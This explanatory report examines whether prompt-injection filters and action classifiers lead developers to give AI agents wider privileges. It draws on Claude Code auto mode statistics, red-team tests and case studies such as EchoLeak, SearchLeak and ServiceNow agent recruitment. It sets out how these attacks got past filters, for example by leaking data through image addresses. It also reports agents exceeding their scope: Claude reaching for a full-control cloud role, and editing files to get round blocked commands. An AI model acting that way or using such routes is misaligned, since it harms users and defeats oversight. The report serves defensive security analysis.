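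In the blocked run, the model attempted forbidden payments in four cases out of five, but a manager who looked only at completed transfers would have found no violations. If the manager took this as evidence that the model could be trusted and removed the block, forbidden payments would start going through. The mailbox assistant's developer could make the same mistake after a year without leaks, by deciding that a rule against sending mail to outside addresses is unnecessary when it could be the reason there were no leaks.

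## Usage data and surveys: what people let agents do with and without a classifier

The most detailed public data on how much freedom people give an agent come from Claude Code and its auto mode, in which an action classifier handles most approvals. Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option in March 2026, made it the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August, and later extended that default to every plan.

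Most of these data concern users of a finished product, so they are less useful for judging whether a protection leads developers to grant wider privileges than for judging whether the extra freedom causes more harm than the protection prevents.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode combines an input filter, which only adds warnings, with the action classifier, which can block a step. Many actions never reach the classifier. For example, Anthropic lets Claude edit files inside the project without a check because the user can review those edits later. The classifier does check shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

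The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, it reasons through the case before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests, the quick step alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second step cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic accepted this trade-off to reduce needless interruptions, and Google Cloud gives similar advice for its input filter.

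When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation of permission modes, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action.

A classifier can also stop an agent from widening its own privileges. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to use a role with full control of the cloud account, and the classifier blocked the attempt.

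### What users allowed without the classifier

Before auto mode became the default, many users had largely stopped checking commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% Anthropic had reported in March. That doesn't prove they were careless, since most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may also reject a plan because they want something different.

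Settings are better evidence because they remove the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules were very broad. A rule that allows any Python program, for example, lets the agent delete files or send data anywhere.

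None of these settings depends on a classifier, so it is harder to conclude that a classifier led a user to give an agent a lot of freedom.

People may also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which uses data from before auto mode existed, reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 did so in over 40%. The comparison covers only users who had signed up since September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out in February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been comfortable with automation from the start, so we can't tell how much any one person changed with experience.

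Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder, however, summarised the same study as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The most common reasons for interrupting were to give Claude missing context or corrections (32%) and to deal with Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users can do either without watching for dangerous commands, which supports The Decoder's more cautious reading.

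### The experiment with paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. The dangerous command never ran, even if a tester approved it.

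The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers rejected only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%, so adding these testers as a second check after the classifier would have achieved little.

The testers let through 910 dangerous commands, about 7.8 times as many as the classifier did. Replacing this kind of human review with the classifier would therefore let fewer through, unless auto mode led Claude to propose at least 7.8 times as many dangerous commands by working longer or on riskier tasks. If the number proposed rose by 25%, about 84% fewer would get through than with the testers.

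The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files are at risk. However, they stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in the session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like fatigue rather than mere indifference. If developers working on their own projects stopped half of such commands, the break-even factor would still be about 4.5.

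The choice of commands probably favours the classifier more. The classifier can recognise a clearly dangerous command from its text, but an agent's real mistakes are often less obvious.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined ordinary work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harmful action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

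The ratio of 2.6 is smaller than in the experiment, but these users had their own work at stake. They also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the tasks they gave Claude. The percentages describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often each mode was flagged. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the two modes would have the same rate of serious harm across all sessions. But the comparison could also understate the benefit of auto mode, because an auto mode session may contain more work than a manual one.

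### Less obvious dangers

The 17% miss rate from March comes from 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user might ask Claude to tidy up a pull request (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier could treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history, which the user never mentioned.

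Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness in *Measuring the Permission Gate* with 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were not. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier doesn't check. When Claude lacked the usual command for a clean-up, it often got the same result by editing a file. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the excessive ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases and don't regard their result as contradicting Anthropic's.

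The text of a command also doesn't always show what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", which removes temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another, because a file in each project defines what "clean" means. A classifier that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on one set of ordinary programming tasks with hidden hazards and a second set in which a harmless-looking tool destroys a file.

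The table compares auto mode with the alternative in each test.

| Test | Without auto mode | With auto mode | Break-even factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dangerous commands | Testers missed 86% | Missed 11% | 7.8 |
| Claude's excessive actions at Anthropic | No checks, so all would run | Missed 17% | About 6 |
| Requests with unclear limits (Ji and colleagues) | No checks, so all would run | Missed 81% | 1.2 |
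| Programming tasks with hazards (Wu and colleagues) | No checks, harm in 19.7% of tasks | Harm in 14.8% | 1.3 |
| Harm hidden inside a tool (Wu and colleagues) | No checks, harm in 71.6% of tasks | Harm in 62.7% | 1.1 |

The last two rows may understate the protection users get, because Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent. The table also doesn't show that people would do better on the harder cases. Someone who approves "make clean" without opening the project file has no more information than the classifier.

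Wu and colleagues built an alternative that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, shows a model what changed, and then keeps or undoes the result. Replacing Claude Code's built-in classifier with this system reduced harm from the hidden tools from 62.7% of tasks to 6.9%. The classifier's main weakness in this test was therefore that it lacked information about what commands would do, rather than that it was too lenient.

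### Attacks on auto mode

Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test indirect prompt injection in July 2026. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

Auto mode contributed little to this result. Only 0.09% of the attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded even with permission checks off, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The test provides clearer evidence about OpenAI's Codex. Attacks on the model GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions, which gives a break-even factor of about 3.3.

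The attacks had been refined against an older Claude model and were not adapted to the models in the test. Repeating one scenario ten times also reveals less than trying ten different scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, 72 trials without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve command after command, but wants more independent confirmation that it resists injection. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download some files before running its tests, using a download tool that actually steals data. He does not see how any version of auto mode would prevent this. Wu and colleagues' hidden-tool test two months later partly supports his concern, though their tools damaged files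 instead of stealing data.

Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* describes a successful attack that followed within weeks. The researcher Rehberger published a chain of steps that beat Claude Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, with variants that worked in three and four of five. These runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that a skilled attacker can succeed.

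The safety company Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming sessions, and Anthropic used the results to give the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. In a set of attacks Anthropic had never seen, the revised classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed.

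### Who gains protection and who loses it

Auto mode adds protection for people who had switched off permission checks. Until the user leaves auto mode, it also suspends rules broad enough to let Claude run any code, such as permission to run every Python program, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip the classifier. For people who relied on those rules, turning on the classifier reduces what the agent can do without a check, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

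Gusto, a company that uses Claude Code, adopted auto mode because its engineers had grown tired of permission prompts and were starting to bypass permission checks altogether. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May 2026 have included at least one block.

Anthropic concedes that people who reviewed every command carefully lose some protection when they rely on a classifier instead. Someone who catches 95% of dangerous commands would let through more than twice as many by relying on a classifier that catches 89%. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

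The overall effect depends on how many people are this careful. Suppose all users face the same number of dangerous commands, and each user either catches every one or performs like the paid testers. Auto mode would then let through more dangerous commands in total than manual review only if more than about 87% of users were perfect reviewers. Given the approval rates and settings, that is very unlikely, at least for obvious dangers.

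The change of default from manual approval to auto mode may particularly affect careful reviewers. Users who were happy to check every command had no reason to choose a setting, because manual approval was already the default. Anthropic keeps the setting of anyone who did choose, sometimes after asking once whether they want to switch. It moves everyone else to auto mode and shows them a notice. A careful reviewer who dismisses the notice loses the approval prompts without having decided that the classifier was good enough.

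Some companies may also replace hard limits with the classifier. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and Anthropic says the company's software development no longer depends on hand-maintained lists of approved commands. Replacing those lists with a classifier gave Garner's agents more freedom if the lists were short and strict, but it may have tightened controls if they resembled the broad rules that many individual users write. Anthropic doesn't describe the lists, so we can't tell which happened.

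Anthropic's decision about auto mode is a clearer example of a developer giving an agent more autonomy because of a protection. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the March launch announcement, recommended using the mode in isolated environments. Five months later, Anthropic made it standard for most individual users, citing the tests of the classifier. Because Anthropic tested the classifier first and published its miss rates, the change looks more like deliberate expansion than false assurance. The decision was right if users' work resembles the experiment with clearly dangerous commands, but the case for it is much weaker if their work resembles the tests with unclear limits or hidden effects.

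### Longer unattended runs

Auto mode adds risk mainly because Claude does more before anyone looks at its work. Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, cites Anthropic data showing that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default.

The factor of nine can't be compared with the break-even factor of 7.8, because a three-hour job contains the same commands whether the agent stops every ten minutes or every ninety. Anthropic found that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which is a better guide to the amount of work. Even that may overstate the effect, since the most active programmers may have been the first to adopt the mode.

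Longer runs also weaken some safeguards that the break-even factor leaves out, such as Claude's habit of asking questions. In the February study, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking, so a user who would have answered "only the local copies" may find out afterwards that Claude chose differently.

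The classifier also considers the user's own instructions. If a user tells Claude not to publish anything before a review, the classifier treats this as a reason to block publication. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and the instruction can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for any restriction that must always hold.

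When Claude runs as a background process, it may have nobody to ask for approval. In March, Anthropic ended such runs once the classifier had blocked too many actions. According to its more recent documentation, Claude skips the blocked action and keeps working. Continuing is convenient when the blocks are mistakes, but it gives an agent following an attacker's instructions more chances to find an action the classifier allows.

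With fewer checks along the way, more depends on the person who reviews the finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by AI agents, made by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last.

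Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient about everything. The size of the agents' pull requests barely changed, so smaller changes don't explain the rise in their approval. Yu, Jia and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, especially because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments. But they didn't measure code quality directly, and if the agents' code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments could have been reasonable.

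These reviewers had no new classifier to reassure them, so the study is not evidence of risk compensation. It does suggest that a company shouldn't count on the final review to catch everything a classifier misses. The reviewer may get tired too, and can't undo some kinds of damage, such as a leaked password.

### Surveys of products and organizations

To test the claim about input filters directly, a survey would need to record whether each organization uses a filter and what its agents can do. It would then need to report the privileges of agents with and without filters separately.

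In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) counted the security features of 21 agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen ask people to approve actions, and 16 let them set boundaries such as which folders the agent may use, so at least ten do both. These totals don't show whether systems with more protection also get wider access in practice. Wang and colleagues note that "always allow" buttons gradually widen an agent's boundaries, with nothing to narrow them again.

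*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) records the autonomy, approval rules and isolation of individual products, which would allow products to be compared. However, it rates Claude Code's autonomy from level 1 to level 4, depending on the mode. Because a single product can cover most of the range, the choices that matter are the ones users make in its settings.

Anthropic's February study is more relevant because it also covers agents that other developers built on its models. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks (67%) than on very simple ones (87%). Anthropic also scored the risk and autonomy of the actions, but its post does not compare the scores of agents with and without safeguards.

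Even that comparison would not show whether input filters lead developers to give agents more privileges. Anthropic counts restricted permissions as a safeguard, so agents with safeguards would have narrower privileges partly by definition. Input filters would need to be counted separately. Claude also based its classifications on what was visible in each request, so it might have missed filters running on the customer's computers.

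A survey of companies would need to cross-tabulate filter use with agent privileges, because separate totals can't show whether the two go together. Suppose 60% of companies have an input filter and 60% have an agent that can send mail without approval. Those totals would result if every company with a filter had such an agent and no company without a filter did, which would fit the claim that filters lead developers to grant more privileges. They would also result if every company without a filter had such an agent but only a third of those with filters did, which would contradict the claim.

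Results from a survey run by a company that sells filters would deserve even less weight, because the company benefits from making unfiltered agents look common and dangerous. A careful survey would check the agents' settings instead of asking managers to describe them. It would also record whether each company installed its filter before or after it widened its agents' access, the kind of timing that WhiteHat's firewall survey left out.

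## Case reports from deployed applications

Security researchers have shown that attacks can get past an injection filter and reach large amounts of company data. Such cases show that an assistant can have both a filter and wide access, but not that one led to the other. No published account of the five cases below describes anyone widening an assistant's access because it had a filter.

| Case | Was an injection filter in place? | What the assistant could reach | Known harm |
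|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (EchoLeak, 2025) | Yes, and the attack passed it | All mail and files the user could open | None |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (SearchLeak, 2026) | Unclear | All mail, meetings and files the user could open | None reported |
| ServiceNow Now Assist (2025) | Yes, and the attack still worked | Records, user roles and outgoing mail | None reported |
| Binance's internal AI tool (2026) | No public account mentions one | Not public, but the attackers reached a service that authorises payments | About $6.34 billion stolen |
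| Claude for Chrome (2026) | The attack used a fake click, not hostile text | Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar | None reported |

### Two leaks from Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their mail, calendars and files. More than 10,000 businesses had connected it to their Microsoft software by mid-2024. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Copilot leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

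Microsoft's injection classifier checked the attacker's email and let it through. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed its instructions. Copilot could read everything the employee could open but couldn't send mail, so it put the stolen data in the address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically requested the image through a Microsoft Teams service on its list of trusted sites, and the data reached the attacker.

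Here, displaying the answer on screen was enough to leak a contract, and a developer might overlook that risk because the assistant had no tool for sending mail. Not having the tool still helped, because the attacker had to get around two more protections after the classifier (a rule that removed outside links and the list of trusted sites) and could not use Copilot to write to colleagues in the employee's name.

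Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately, and Microsoft fixed it in May 2025, a month before Aim published its findings. The fix was on Microsoft's own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything, and Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and some kinds of links from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using messages from outside the company in some situations. These options restore a boundary between outsiders' mail and internal data, but Copilot may then miss relevant information.

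The security company Varonis discovered a similar leak a year later in Copilot's search page for businesses, and described it in *SearchLeak* (2026). The victim had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated text inside the link as the victim's own request, searched the victim's mail and put what it found in the address of an image. This time Microsoft's search engine, Bing, fetched the image. A guardrail on Copilot's output should have turned the image into harmless text, but it acted only once the answer was complete, after the browser had requested the image.

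Varonis was surprised that the attack worked despite the "additional guardrails" expected in the business version, but doesn't say whether those guardrails included an input filter. A filter that checked only incoming mail would have missed the text in the link.

The search page mainly looks things up, so it does less than Copilot's general chat. In OWASP's terms, it had narrow functionality but broad permissions. Varonis points out that this was enough for an attacker, because the search covered everything the user could open, potentially including login codes, salaries and acquisition plans. The Next Web reports that Microsoft registered the flaw on June 4, 2026, and rated it critical. Varonis published its account on June 15, after Microsoft had fixed the flaw, and mentions no victims.

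Neither account explains why Microsoft gave Copilot so much access. The obvious reason is that an assistant has to be able to read a company's documents to search them, with or without a filter. But Microsoft also let Copilot combine outsiders' emails with internal documents in one prompt, which Reddy and Gujral criticise as a violation of least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task requires. Microsoft might have kept the two apart if it had had no classifier to check the emails, but confirming this would require its internal records.

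### Agents that recruit other agents

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle requests such as IT support tickets. Its Now Assist agents can send one another requests for help with a task. In November 2025, Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the security company AppOmni, published an attack on this feature.

Costello created an account that could submit tickets but not read other people's, and put hostile instructions in a ticket. When an administrator ran a ticket-sorting agent on the ticket, it called a more powerful agent that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's own ticket, which he could read. In other tests, the agents gave an attacker's account administrator rights and emailed records out of the system. The agents could do this because they ran with the permissions of the administrator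 who started the task rather than those of the person who wrote the ticket.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the main test. The test shows that turning it on was not enough, but it doesn't show how good the detector was, because Costello doesn't say whether the feature was set to block attacks or only record them.

By default, ServiceNow put agents deployed in the same place on one team and let them find and recruit each other, often without the customer realising. A company might add one agent to sort tickets and another to edit records without deciding that the first could use the second. Its administrators might feel safe because the injection protection was on, but that feeling didn't lead them to grant the extra access.

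ServiceNow chose the defaults. It told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended and updated its documentation to make this clearer. Its reply is partly reasonable, because customers can put agents on separate teams or require approval for powerful tools, and Costello agrees that the attack depends on settings customers control. But he also says most administrators don't know about the components that let agents find each other, and people are unlikely to change a setting for something they don't know exists. ServiceNow may have been more comfortable with these defaults because it also offered injection protection, but there is no public evidence of that.

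### Binance's loosened permissions

On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.34 billion in digital assets from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Makhana Mornings' *Binance's incident report puts developer access in focus* (2026) summarises the company's preliminary report. During a fake recruitment process, an engineer downloaded a technical test that contained malware. The attackers then moved between developers' computers until they reached a service that authorises transactions. By November 3, Binance counted about $2.85 billion of that as frozen or intercepted.

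Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that the attackers also used a tampered developer tool and one of Binance's internal AI tools. Binance's report does not establish that an AI planned or carried out the theft on its own. Security executive Ori Segal argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

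Binance is the only one of the five cases in which a senior person gave a reason for wide access. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026), co-chief executive He Yi said in November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI. *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that she said the theft may be linked to overly broad access granted while introducing internal AI tools. Binance has not yet established the final technical cause, and it isn't clear whether she meant employees' permissions, the tools' own, or both.

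He Yi's explanation supports one alternative to risk compensation, that companies grant wide access because they want AI to be useful quickly. It doesn't fully rule out risk compensation, because an "AI push" explains why Binance wanted to loosen its permissions but not why its staff thought this was safe. They may have been relying on some other protection.

An input filter might not have helped anyway, because someone who controls an engineer's computer may be able to give an AI tool instructions in the engineer's name without needing to hide them in an email or file.

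Binance responded mainly by reducing access. It rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). According to EconoTimes, Binance will give employees only the information they need for their jobs, is setting up isolated environments on company devices, and will have three outside firms audit its security. It also tested staff with simulated phishing and similar tricks, and gave serious warnings to the seven who failed.

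### An approval step that limited the danger

Claude for Chrome is Anthropic's assistant for the Chrome browser. In July 2026, the company Manifold Security disclosed a flaw that let any other extension in the same browser take control of the assistant. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that Claude ran any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but never checked that the click came from the user. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's mail, documents and calendar.

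Manifold rated the flaw as high severity under the default settings, but as critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", because Claude would then read the data silently. The flaw and the accounts Claude could reach were the same in both settings, so the higher rating is due to autonomy alone. The ratings are Manifold's judgment of how bad an attack could be, not a measurement of harm.

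This is the clearest of the five cases in which narrower privileges reduced the danger, and a text filter could not have caught the attack. Manifold still considered the default setting a high risk, so the protection was only partial. The protection also depends on users noticing something wrong, which the paid testers of Claude Code rarely did.

### What case reports leave out

People rarely have a reason to report an attack that a filter stopped. Suppose 2,000 companies have a filter that misses 5% of attacks and another 2,000 have no filter. Each company faces one attack, which has a one in ten chance of working if nothing blocks it. About 200 of the unfiltered companies and ten of the filtered ones will have a leak. Anyone who studied only those ten would find that the filter had failed every time, even though filters had prevented about 190 other leaks.

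The same selection can make filters appear to cause wide access. Suppose half of the companies in each group have a wide assistant, so filters have no effect on privileges. If only leaks from wide assistants are serious enough to publish, five of the ten leaks at filtered companies will become known. All five will involve both a failed filter and excessive access, as someone who believes that filters backfire would expect.

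Security companies add to this by choosing which attacks to look for and publish. Beating a well-known company's protection makes a better story than finding that it works. AppOmni's article promotes the company's product for monitoring agents, and Varonis invites readers to book a demonstration of its software. Their findings are still credible, since Microsoft fixed the flaw Varonis found and ServiceNow confirmed the behaviour Costello described. But we can't infer from these cases how common such problems are.

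A related problem is that counting every such entry in an incident database as an attack would overstate the harm so far. For example, an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes what the flaw allowed attackers to steal, while Varonis describes a demonstration with no known victims.

Reports also seldom record why a developer granted access, and even a major inquiry can misunderstand people's motives. After reading the official report on the 1986 Challenger explosion, the sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find managers who had knowingly broken the rules. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that she found "something completely different" in the underlying documents. The investigators had misread how NASA's staff made decisions because they had not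 understood the staff's technical language.

Documents written before an attack would be better evidence about filters than explanations given afterwards. If a developer wrote in a request for wider access that the filter made it safe, and the security department approved the request for that reason, the third link of the claim would be hard to dispute for that company. A postmortem could at least include the dates when the company installed the filter and granted each permission.

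### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan concludes that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct. She calls the process behind it the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept departures from safety standards. She covers the years in which NASA got used to damage to the first seal, while Sagan's account of Challenger concentrates on the night before the launch, when managers remembered the second seal.

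On several flights, hot gas eroded the rubber seals in the space shuttle's boosters. Each time, engineers studied the damage and made a repair, and NASA flew the shuttle again. According to Retro Report, the second seal kept the gas from escaping each time, so NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping to redesign the joint. Vaughan writes that NASA's staff "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk."

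Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the warnings were easy to misread at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. They attributed some of the worst damage to unusual conditions that were unlikely to recur. When minor damage became common, they took it as a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. NASA also had a schedule to keep, and the officials who reviewed each launch depended on the project engineers' own analysis.

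The shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster before Challenger's last flight. If we treat those flights as independent and equally risky, 24 successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 12%.

Vaughan's history is some of the best evidence that a working backup can change what an organization will accept. But NASA was also under pressure to launch, and it might have tolerated the damage for a while without the second seal. Vaughan also found that staff felt sure they had done everything possible for safety because they had followed all the rules, and this may be a closer match for many companies. A developer whose company requires an input filter could feel just as sure after installing one.

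### Does a quiet record lead to wider access?

In December 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who later beat Claude Code's auto mode, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay titled *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison (2025) discusses it in a piece of the same name. Rehberger argues that companies increasingly let unreliable AI output trigger important actions. Because this usually goes well, they become less careful or drop human oversight, and mistake a lack of successful attacks for strong security.

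His argument differs from Vaughan's because NASA's engineers could inspect the damaged seals after each flight, whereas a company whose filter misses an attack may see no sign of it. The nearest equivalent to a damaged seal is a published demonstration such as EchoLeak, which gave Microsoft a warning without harming anyone.

Microsoft took that warning seriously. It repaired both Copilot flaws and didn't treat the lack of known attacks as proof of safety. But the second flaw leaked data in the same basic way as the first, through an image fetched via a trusted Microsoft service, and Copilot could still read everything its user could. This resembles NASA's habit of repairing the latest damage and flying again. It also resembles ordinary software maintenance, in which a company fixes flaws as people find them and keeps selling a useful product.

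ServiceNow's reply to Costello looks more like normalization, because the company described the behaviour behind a successful attack as intended. But ServiceNow kept the defaults after Costello had shown it the attack, so the reason can't be that it had never seen one. The lack of real victims may have influenced the decision, or ServiceNow may have considered the settings the customer's responsibility.

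Binance resembles NASA in how its old precautions faded. EconoTimes reports that strict separation between departments had guided Binance's security since a breach in 2019, but that the company loosened some permissions in 2026. Vaughan similarly found that some of NASA's improvements after Challenger had been undone by 2003, when damage from a piece of foam destroyed the shuttle Columbia. But He Yi blamed the AI push, which is closer to the pressure of NASA's launch schedule than to the false confidence Rehberger describes after a quiet period.

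Willison wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused economic harm that made headlines. The Binance theft made headlines and led Binance to restrict access. But nobody has established that the theft involved prompt injection, and other companies may conclude only that they should warn their engineers about fake job interviews.

Rehberger's argument could also explain what might look like risk compensation. If companies relax as time passes without an incident, an assistant's privileges will grow whether or not it has a filter. A researcher who compared its access before and after the filter was installed could mistake this growth for an effect of the filter. Dated records of permissions would help separate the two, because risk compensation should produce a jump soon after installation and normalization a slower increase.

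If a developer grants a little more access after every month without an incident, a filter that postpones the first incident gives them more time to do so. The filter would then have led to wider privileges even if the developer never thought about the filter, so the fourth link of the claim could hold without the first.

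## Guidance and design rules for setting privileges

In published advice about agents, some companies that sell filters present them as a way to give agents more freedom, while security agencies tell developers to restrict an agent's access even if it has a filter. This advice is weak evidence about whether filters lead developers to widen privileges, because developers may not read or follow it. But some of it consists of design rules under which adding a filter does not change an agent's privileges.

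### What vendors tell developers

Lakera (2025), which sells an injection filter called Lakera Guard, writes, "Guardrails enable, not limit, autonomy." A developer could take this to mean that a filter makes an agent's existing access safer, or that buying one justifies granting more. The rest of the article fits the first reading better, because Lakera tells developers to start with least privilege for each tool and calls tool isolation "the first line of defense". However, the slogan appears in the summary at the top, and Lakera also promises that developers can add its filter with a single line of code. Restricting an assistant's tools takes longer, so a busy developer may add the filter and leave the tools unrestricted.

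Straiker, another security vendor, recommends treating all outside content as untrusted "until a detection layer has evaluated it", and then limiting what agents can do. A developer could wrongly take "until" to mean that any email that passes can be trusted.

Lakera also reports that only 14% of organizations with agents in production have guardrails that work while the agent is running. Lakera benefits from making guardrails look scarce, but if the figure is roughly right, filters can't be the reason for wide privileges at most of the other organizations. In addition, 19% of organizations told Lakera they had high confidence in their protections for agents. Some may be confident in protections they don't have, but Lakera doesn't say whether the two figures cover the same organizations.

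### What security agencies and reviewers tell developers

In May 2026, six agencies from five countries issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). They tell organizations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this excludes even the narrow mailbox assistant, because employees' mail is often sensitive. Many companies already use such assistants, so practice can differ greatly from official advice.

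The agencies recommend injection filters but say that input controls only "partially mitigate" common risks. They want organizations to test regularly whether an agent can get around its filters and other safeguards. They also say adding guardrails and constraints "helps build confidence" in an agent. Such confidence is the first step in the argument that filters backfire, but it does no harm if the tests justify it.

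Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six, published further interim advice on August 20, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorized actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC warned against relying solely on safeguards built into a model or agent framework. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that organizations should decide how much autonomy an agent needs and how much risk they accept before choosing controls.

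A developer who follows that order can't use a filter to justify more autonomy. But the NCSC also lists classifiers among the extra safeguards for agents whose risk would otherwise be too high. A company could cite this to approve a broadly privileged assistant that it would have rejected without a filter. This would be risk compensation under official guidance, and it is reasonable only if the classifier reduces the risk as much as the company thinks.

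David C, writing for the NCSC in 2025, is more sceptical of filters. He tells developers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct access to every tool the model can call. He advises them to focus on using ordinary software to limit what the system can do, rather than only trying to keep hostile text out. He suggests that a language model may be wrong for the job if the remaining risk is too high. OWASP's entry on excessive agency recommends similar restrictions.

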